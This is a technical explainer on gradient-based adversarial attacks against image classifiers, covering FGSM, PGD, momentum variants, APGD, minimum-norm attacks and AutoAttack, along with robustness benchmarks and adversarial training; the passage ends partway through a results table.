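# Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers and Defences Based on Averaging

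## What is an adversarial image, and how is an attack on a classifier measured?

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has made small, deliberate changes to so that the classifier returns a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues documented the effect in 2013. They also found, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts, that adversarial images transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools another with a different design and different training data.

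Most experiments on the subject use one or more of five public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST has greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and Fashion-MNIST has items of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, truck and aeroplane, and CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger photographs, which are usually fed to networks at 224 by 224 pixels. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) points out that many defences that looked good on MNIST failed on harder pictures, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

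### From pixels to a loss

A CIFAR-10 picture enters the network as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for the red, green and blue value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call this list x. The network passes x through a series of layers, which combine the numbers using stored multipliers called weights, and the last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

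p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the highest probability becomes the label. To measure error, training normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. If a change to the pixels moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of the correct class drops to 0.35, the classifier predicts the second class with probability 0.57, and the loss rises to 1.05.

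The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights: it holds the picture fixed and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and nudging the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The same procedure, backpropagation, computes both gradients at similar cost. For cross-entropy, the pixel gradient has a simple form, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out:

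∇_x L = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the others, with the largest increases going to wrong classes that already have some probability. If the network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, every factor in the formula is close to zero, so the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

### The attack and its budget

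The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes as long as x, that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. The number ε is the budget. The loss stands in for the real aim, a wrong label, because the label itself jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. It is an imperfect stand-in. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees a wrong label and a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a right one, but in between either can happen. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step along the sign of the gradient; projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each.

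The bars around δ denote a norm, a measure of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 1.74, well over the L2 limit. The L2 budget would let the attacker move a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget forbids, or all of them by about 2.3/255. Because the two budgets allow different changes, a robustness figure means little unless its norm and budget are stated.

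*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, because changes of this size should leave the true label unchanged. This can fail when the budget is too large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, but an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square.

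*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors identify the resulting images almost perfectly, and warns that results on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits match real threats badly. They still defend these limits because a classifier that fails under a small, well-defined change will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

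### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget and the attacker's goal are both part of a threat model, the set of assumptions under which a defence is supposed to hold. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the output probabilities, or sometimes just the label, and must find a harmful change by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target, hoping that it also works there.

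Carlini and colleagues insist that a serious test must assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. If the defence draws new random numbers for each image, the attacker must know their distribution but need not know their values. If it adds the same random vector to every output, the test must assume the attacker knows that vector, because anyone can work it out by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to weaker kinds of attack, but not the reverse.

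### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly means accounting for all of these perturbations, which is NP-hard for the usual norm limits even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. No practical method therefore exists for networks of realistic size, so researchers run attacks instead.

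An attack can give only an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy. If it finds adversarial images for 400 of 1,000 test pictures, the robust accuracy is at most 60%. It could be lower, because the attack may have missed adversarial images for some of the other 600. Mathematical certificates give a lower limit by proving, for particular pictures, that no adversarial image exists within the budget, but this limit is often far below the one from attacks.

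The upper limit can be very loose. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 network with two gradient methods under the same budget. The network's accuracy was 89.48% under the method that used the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under the other, which used a different loss. To make such overestimates rarer, they assembled AutoAttack, a set of three gradient-based attacks and one query-based attack, all with fixed settings. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Of 49 non-random defended networks, all but one scored lower under AutoAttack than in their designers' own tests, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

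AutoAttack also gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. One network with an unusual activation function had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists the same network at 7.40%, after two of AutoAttack's component attacks were rerun with more random restarts.

### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

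minimise over weights θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack. At each training step, the program attacks the current network on a batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained this way labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when run on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when the perturbations were transferred from a separately trained copy.

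Later work improved these figures with larger networks and far more data. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, still listed first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images and reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The loss of clean accuracy is usually larger than in that best case. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or the nearest available design.

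| Test set and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

The last column is approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related design, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The drawback still explains why researchers keep looking for alternatives that reduce it, and averaging is one candidate.

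### Why adversarial images exist

Researchers have not agreed on why such small changes can fool a classifier. The oldest influential explanation, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is that networks behave almost linearly in spaces with many dimensions. For example, a purely linear score is a sum of terms w_i x_i. If every weight has size m, moving each of 3,072 values by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by about 96m. Random signs would typically change it by under 2m, because most of the contributions cancel. This explains why random noise is harmless while an attack of the same size, which aligns the changes, is not. The explanation fits less well with the fact that many-step attacks are stronger than FGSM, because one step would already be optimal if the loss were truly linear within the budget.

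Other researchers look to geometry. In high-dimensional shapes such as the sphere or the cube, any division into a few sizeable regions leaves most points close to a border, as *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) summarises. Ali Shafahi and colleagues turned this fact into a bound. In the form given by *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a random picture from a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial image within L2 distance ε with probability at least

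1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the peak density of that class's pictures in pixel space. With a fixed average change per pixel, ε grows with the size of the picture, and the bound approaches 1 as long as U stays bounded. That condition carries much of the weight, since real photographs crowd into a tiny part of pixel space and U may be enormous. Nor can the number of pixels explain why networks that take in the same 3,072 values range from 0% to over 73% robust accuracy.

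Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary training picks up patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice, and that an attacker can reverse these patterns with a small change to the image. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in a simple statistical model that robust classification needs many more training examples than ordinary classification. The gains from synthetic training images are consistent with their result.

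Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) make the most recent proposal in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They asked how much of pixel space a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. To sample that region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class that probability. They then measured how many directions the samples spread over, using a quantity that equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. This quantity was about 3,060 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class, or about 20 by a second method. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to almost any picture, so a small change to the picture is enough to move it into the region.

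Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust ones. Salvatore and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness requires shrinking the region. The correlation is clear, but the sampling method makes it harder to interpret. In a fragile network, a noise picture needs only a slight change to reach a probability of 0.9, so the samples stay close to the original noise and keep its spread over all dimensions. The high measured dimension could therefore be an effect of fragility as easily as a cause.

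### What a defender can average

Averaging defences replace a single prediction with a combination of several. There are four things to average over:

- **Networks:** the defender trains several classifiers and averages their outputs, which makes an ensemble.
- **Altered images:** one network classifies many copies of the picture, each with random noise, cropping or resizing.
- **Weights:** a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed set, and averages the predictions of many draws.
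- **Layers within one network:** small classifiers attached to intermediate layers each make a prediction, and the defender combines them.

Results for defences that draw random numbers at prediction time are hard to compare with the figures above. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from the leaderboard because randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and standard attacks much weaker, often without making the classifier substantially more robust. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from attacks tailored to each one.

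## How do FGSM and its variants compute a perturbation?

The gradient at an image describes the loss only very close to that image. FGSM extrapolates from this gradient to the edge of the perturbation budget in a single step. Its variants compute the gradient at several points and differ in which points they use, how they combine the gradients and how far they move at each step.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

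Write g for the gradient ∇_x L(x, y), with one slope g_i for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The attacker controls only the sum. An L-infinity limit lets every δ_i take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, choosing +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

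δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε Σ_i |g_i|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this rule and gave it its name. It costs one gradient call, which is one pass forward through the network to compute the loss and one pass back to compute the slopes. The attacker then clips any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

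If every weight in the previous section's linear score over 3,072 pixel values has a size of 0.01, and a positive score means "cat", the sign step with ε = 8/255 lowers a cat picture's score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. Pixel changes of the same size but with random signs typically shift the score by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017 (one standard deviation). The logistic function turns a score of 0.9 into a 71% probability of "cat". The sign step changes the label of a picture with that score, while random signs would do so only if they shifted the score by more than 50 standard deviations.

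For a classifier of this kind, the expansion gives the worst possible perturbation, because the loss always rises as the score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on a logistic regression that separated handwritten threes from sevens, where FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Under an L2 limit the best step is different, because movement spent on one pixel value is no longer available to the others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give the corresponding rule, the fast gradient method:

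δ = ε · g / ‖g‖_2

If two values have slopes of 3 and 1, this step moves the first value three times as far as the second, whereas the sign step moves both equally. The sign step depends only on the sign of each slope, so slopes of around one billionth move pixel values as far as slopes of around one. A pixel value is unchanged only if its slope is exactly zero.

A targeted attack uses the same formula with the target class t in place of the correct class and a minus sign in front, so that the loss for the target falls. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the least likely class, the one to which the network assigned the lowest probability. An untargeted attack on ImageNet's thousand classes often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, while targeting the least likely class might cause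 the network to label a dog as an aeroplane.

### Random starts and repeated steps

FGSM's main weakness is that it assumes the slope at the original image holds all the way to the edge of the budget. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that pixel space divides into regions within which the logits are an exactly linear function of the pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed straight lines through these regions and found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions. The line between them also crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction did. The paper overstates this result as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial images, since the loss can still climb steadily across many boundaries if the slope changes little at each. The result is still a good reason to measure the gradient at more than one point.

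The cheapest change is to measure it somewhere else. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, proposed R+FGSM, which first takes a random step of size α and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is a list of random normal numbers

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇_x L(x′, y))

Tramèr and colleagues set α to ε/2, so a pixel value moves by the full ε if the random sign and the gradient sign agree, and returns to where it began if they disagree. On the linear classifier above, R+FGSM would shift the score by only about 0.48, half as much as FGSM. But when they compared the two attacks on five ImageNet networks, using the least-likely class as the target, R+FGSM was stronger on all five. The gradient at the original image must therefore have been such a poor guide to the loss further away that the random step helped,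 even though it halved the average movement in the direction of the gradient sign.

Kurakin and colleagues took the other route and repeated the step. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at x_0 = x and applies

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original and within the range an image file can store. If ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a value that began at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8 and 20 when ε is 16.

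The same attack is also called I-FGSM, though some papers use that name for a version with a smaller step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defines I-FGSM with α = ε/T for T steps, so the total change can never exceed the budget ε and the attacker doesn't need to clip to it. However, a pixel value that reverses direction at any step cannot reach ε. For example, one that moves up in seven steps out of ten and down in three ends at 0.4ε.

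PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, combines repeated steps with a random start. The attack draws x_0 uniformly from all the images within the budget and then applies

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

where Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity limit, projection is the same clipping as in BIM. For an L2 limit, the step follows g/‖g‖_2, and projection shrinks a perturbation that has become too long back to length ε. The step size is usually well above ε/T. Twenty steps of 2/255, for example, let a pixel value travel five times the budget of 8/255, so it can reach one edge, turn round and still reach the other.

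Random starts also let the attacker run PGD several times from different points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were almost the same, with no high outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss than PGD does. The experiment measured the cross-entropy loss that PGD reached, not how often it changed the label.

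### Momentum and averaged gradients

BIM and PGD forget each gradient as soon as they have used it. The momentum method of Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total:

m_{t+1} = μ · m_t + ∇_x L(x_t, y) / ‖∇_x L(x_t, y)‖_1

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(m_{t+1})

The total m starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components, puts the gradients on the same scale, since their raw sizes can vary greatly between steps. When μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM.

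If the normalised slopes for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1 in some small unit, I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With μ = 1 the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Dong and colleagues wanted these steadier updates mainly for transfer attacks, arguing that a greedy search settles into a local maximum specific to the network it was run on. A later version, NI-FGSM, uses Nesterov's optimisation method and computes the gradient at x_t + αμm_t, where the accumulated momentum is about to move the image.

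Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, added an average over space to this average over time. Their VMI-FGSM draws N random points x^i around the current image and computes

V(x_t) = (1/N) Σ_i ∇_x L(x^i, y) − ∇_x L(x_t, y)

They call V the gradient variance, but it is a difference and contains no squares: the average gradient of the neighbourhood minus the gradient at its centre. The next step adds it as a correction before updating the momentum:

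m_{t+1} = μ · m_t + (g_t + V(x_{t−1})) / ‖g_t + V(x_{t−1})‖_1

Here g_t is the gradient at x_t, and the correction V is zero at the first step. If V were computed at the current point, the two copies of g_t would cancel and leave exactly the neighbourhood average. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in that form, but the original algorithm takes V from the previous step, so the cancellation is only approximate. Either way, the attacker approximately follows a smoothed version of the loss, in which averaging has removed much of the fine structure around the image.

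Wang and He used N = 20 and drew the random points from a box 1.5 times as wide as the budget. The points can fall outside the budget because they only supply gradients and never become the final image. Ten steps take about 210 gradient calls, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. For transfer tests, Wang and colleagues give the usual settings as a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. That budget is twice the one common for white-box tests on CIFAR-10.

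### An adaptive step size

PGD requires the attacker to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes a network look robust. Auto-PGD (APGD), by Croce and Hein, chooses it automatically. For an L-infinity limit, each step computes

z = Π( x_k + η · sign(∇_x L(x_k, y)) )

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

The last term adds momentum by repeating a quarter of the previous move. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted box, so the early steps move from one side to the other. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η at a checkpoint if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if it did not do so at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so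 far.

The gaps between checkpoints depend on the length of the run, so a longer run explores for longer before it narrows its search. The user sets only the number of steps. On adversarially trained networks, including Mądry's own, APGD reached higher cross-entropy losses than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes. The losses at which Mądry and colleagues saw PGD level off were therefore slightly below the maximum.

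### Which loss to follow

The formulas so far do not specify the loss L. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but it depends on the probability of the correct class, whereas the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 1. If every wrong class has a logit of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is 2.21 and the predicted label is still correct. If one wrong class has a logit of 1.5 and the other eight have −5, the loss is only 0.98 but the predicted label is wrong. Maximising cross-entropy would therefore favour the first outcome over the misclassification.

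The logit margin, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced for their own attack, avoids this problem by comparing the correct class with its strongest rival:

margin = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i

It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. In the example it is −0.1 for the first outcome and 0.5 for the second.

The tiny gradient of cross-entropy on a very confident network also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no label, but the computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, so that even a sign step doesn't change the image. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD found few adversarial images. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made PGD far more effective.

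The margin can also suffer from extreme scaling, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from the largest, z_(1), to the smallest, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator cancels any common factor. The denominator runs to the third-largest logit because a ratio to the second would always equal −1 while the label is correct, which would leave no slope. The three-class logits from the worked example of cross-entropy show how the losses compare:

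| Logits (first class correct) | Label | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | right | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 40, 20, 10 | right | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.67 |
| 2.5, 3, 1 | wrong | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A targeted version of DLR puts the target class's logit in the numerator and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator, which keeps the ratio from becoming constant when the target has the third-largest logit. Across 43 networks, the margin loss was at most five percentage points better than DLR and up to 21 points worse, so DLR is the safer default. DLR needs at least three classes, or four for the targeted version.

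### Looking for the smallest perturbation

The attacks above fix the budget and maximise the loss. Minimum-norm attacks reverse the problem and look for

the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a wrong label.

The result is a distance for each picture, and these distances give the robust accuracy for every budget ε. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and whose distance exceeds ε. As with other attacks, the measured value is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring robust accuracy across the whole range of budgets. When they varied the L2 budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences, 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking. Their set mixed networks trained against different norms, which makes such changes more likely, but the result still shows that a ranking at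 one budget does not determine the ranking at others.

The earliest attack on neural networks also had this aim. According to *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise c‖δ‖² plus the loss for a chosen target class.

DeepFool, by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses geometry instead. For a linear two-class classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest way to the boundary is perpendicular to it:

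δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖_2²

In the cat example, a picture with a score of 0.9 lies at an L2 distance of 1.62 from the boundary, and the perpendicular step changes every pixel value by about 7.5/255, compared with the full 8/255 for FGSM. For a real network, DeepFool linearises the difference between the correct logit and each other logit, steps to the nearest of the resulting boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports that DeepFool fools networks about as often as FGSM does, using smaller perturbations. DeepFool stops once it crosses the boundary, even if another part of the boundary is closer to the original picture.

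The Carlini-Wagner attack is slower and more thorough. In its L2 form, for an untargeted attack, it minimises

‖δ‖_2² + c · max( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i , 0 )

The second term is a penalty that applies while the label is correct. If c is too small, the perturbation stays tiny and the label never changes, but a c that is too large makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the best c, running a full optimisation for each value it tries. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 without clipping, it writes each as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and optimises v, which may be any number. *AuxBlocks* (2019) notes that the attack also has L0 and L-infinity versions, where L0 counts how many values change, and that it takes far more computation than FGSM.

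Two later methods reach small perturbations without the search over c. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), by Jérôme Rony and colleagues, is an L2 attack that keeps a current radius ε_k. At each step it moves the perturbation along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy loss to get a new direction d, and then rescales the result to the new radius:

x_{k+1} = x + ε_{k+1} · d / ‖d‖_2

The radius shrinks by 5% if the classifier mislabels the current image and grows by 5% if it does not, so the search keeps crossing the decision boundary and closes in on a point near the original image.

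The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, linearises the boundary as DeepFool does but stays tied to the original picture. It computes the step d_k from the current image to the linearised boundary and the step d_0 from the original image to the same boundary, and mixes the two:

x_{k+1} = (1 − a)(x_k + 1.05 d_k) + a(x + 1.05 d_0)

The weight a is at most 0.1, and the factor 1.05 makes each step overshoot slightly. Whenever the classifier mislabels the new image, FAB records the image if it is the closest to the original so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continues.

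Scionis and colleagues combined the two families by turning APGD into a minimum-norm attack. Their version shrinks the budget after each success and grows it after each failure. The starting budget comes from the same first-order expansion as FGSM. For an L-infinity limit, it is the gap to the boundary divided by Σ_i |g_i|. In the cat example, this gives 0.9/30.72 ≈ 7.5/255, which is the exact minimum because the classifier is linear.

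### AutoAttack

The four parts of AutoAttack, with their fixed settings, are:

- **APGD on cross-entropy:** one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- **APGD on targeted DLR:** nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.
- **Targeted FAB:** nine runs of 100 steps against the same nine classes.
- **Square Attack:** one run of 5,000 queries, which changes the picture by random search.

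The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein chose targeted runs because these gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Targeting also saves computation for FAB, because the untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with a thousand classes. Croce and Hein left the cross-entropy run untargeted partly because it was the strongest of the four attacks against randomised defences.

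Croce and Hein also changed their attack for classifiers that draw random numbers at prediction time. They averaged 20 gradients at the same point before each APGD step, and they left out FAB because it returns images almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the next random draw can restore the correct label.

When all four parts of AutoAttack fail on an image, they have used 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on it. The table gives the typical amount of computation for AutoAttack and the single attacks. The amounts for PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN depend most on the user's settings.

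| Attack | Norm | Gradient calls per image | Loss | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity; L2 as the fast gradient method | 1 | Cross-entropy | Quick test, cheap images for training |
| R+FGSM | L-infinity | 1 | Cross-entropy | Avoiding a misleading slope at the original image |
| BIM | L-infinity | 10 at a budget of 8/255 | Cross-entropy | Stronger white-box attack |
| PGD | L-infinity, L2 | 7 to 100 per start | Cross-entropy or margin | White-box test, adversarial training |
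| MI-FGSM | L-infinity, L2 | 10 | Cross-entropy | Transfer |
| VMI-FGSM | L-infinity | About 210 | Cross-entropy | Transfer |
| APGD | L-infinity, L2 | 100 per run in AutoAttack | Cross-entropy or DLR | White-box test without tuning |
| DeepFool | Mainly L2 | One per class at each step | Logit differences | Fast estimate of the smallest perturbation |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0, L2, L-infinity | Thousands | Logit margin | Close estimate of the smallest perturbation |
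| DDN | L2 | 100 to 1,000 | Cross-entropy | Small perturbation at moderate cost |
| FAB | L1, L2, L-infinity | 100 per target class in AutoAttack | Logit differences | Small perturbation, check on APGD |
| AutoAttack | L-infinity, L2 | Up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | Several | Standard measurement of robust accuracy |

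## Why does one gradient attack succeed where another fails on the same network?

AutoAttack runs four attacks because each misses adversarial images that another finds. An attack may miss an image because of the network, such as a strongly curved loss or extreme confidence, or because of the attacker's settings, such as the step size. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell why an attack failed, because a rounding error in the gradient can produce the same high accuracy as real robustness.

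### Curvature and overshooting

FGSM treats the loss as a straight line from the original picture to the edge of the budget. The next term of the expansion shows what this leaves out:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

H_ij is the rate at which the slope for pixel value i changes with pixel value j. The term containing H_ij grows with the square of the step length, so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter.

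Suppose the attacker may change a single pixel value by up to 8 units, and the logit margin, which is positive when the label is wrong, follows the curve

m(δ) = −1 + 0.6δ − 0.07δ²

| Change δ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line prediction of the margin | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.80 |
| True margin | −1.00 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.68 |
| Slope at that point | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.52 |

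The slope at the original picture is positive, so FGSM moves the value to δ = 8, where the label is still correct. Any δ between about 2.3 and 6.3 would have produced a wrong label. BIM with steps of 1 enters that range at its third step and then moves back and forth between 4 and 5. Repeating the gradient step helps only if the step size suits the curve. With steps of 8, the attack keeps jumping between 0 and 8, and ten steps of 0.2 end at δ = 2, just below the range.

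Tramèr and colleagues measured this error on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with ordinary training. On average, one step towards the least likely class reached only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. The two perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. At a budget of 16/256, one step still made the network mislabel 69.6% of the pictures, but two steps raised this to 86.3%.

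### Training on one-step images

In an ordinary network, curvature is a by-product of training. Adversarial training with FGSM images gives the network an incentive to increase it, because the loss on those images can become small in two ways. In a robust network, every perturbation within the budget is harmless:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≈ 0

In the other case, harmful perturbations exist but FGSM does not find them:

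L(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. They found it in two ImageNet networks trained on adversarial images made with the one-step, least-likely-class attack. The table shows the percentage of images each network mislabelled. The attacks had a budget of 16/256.

| Network | Training | No attack | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
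|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
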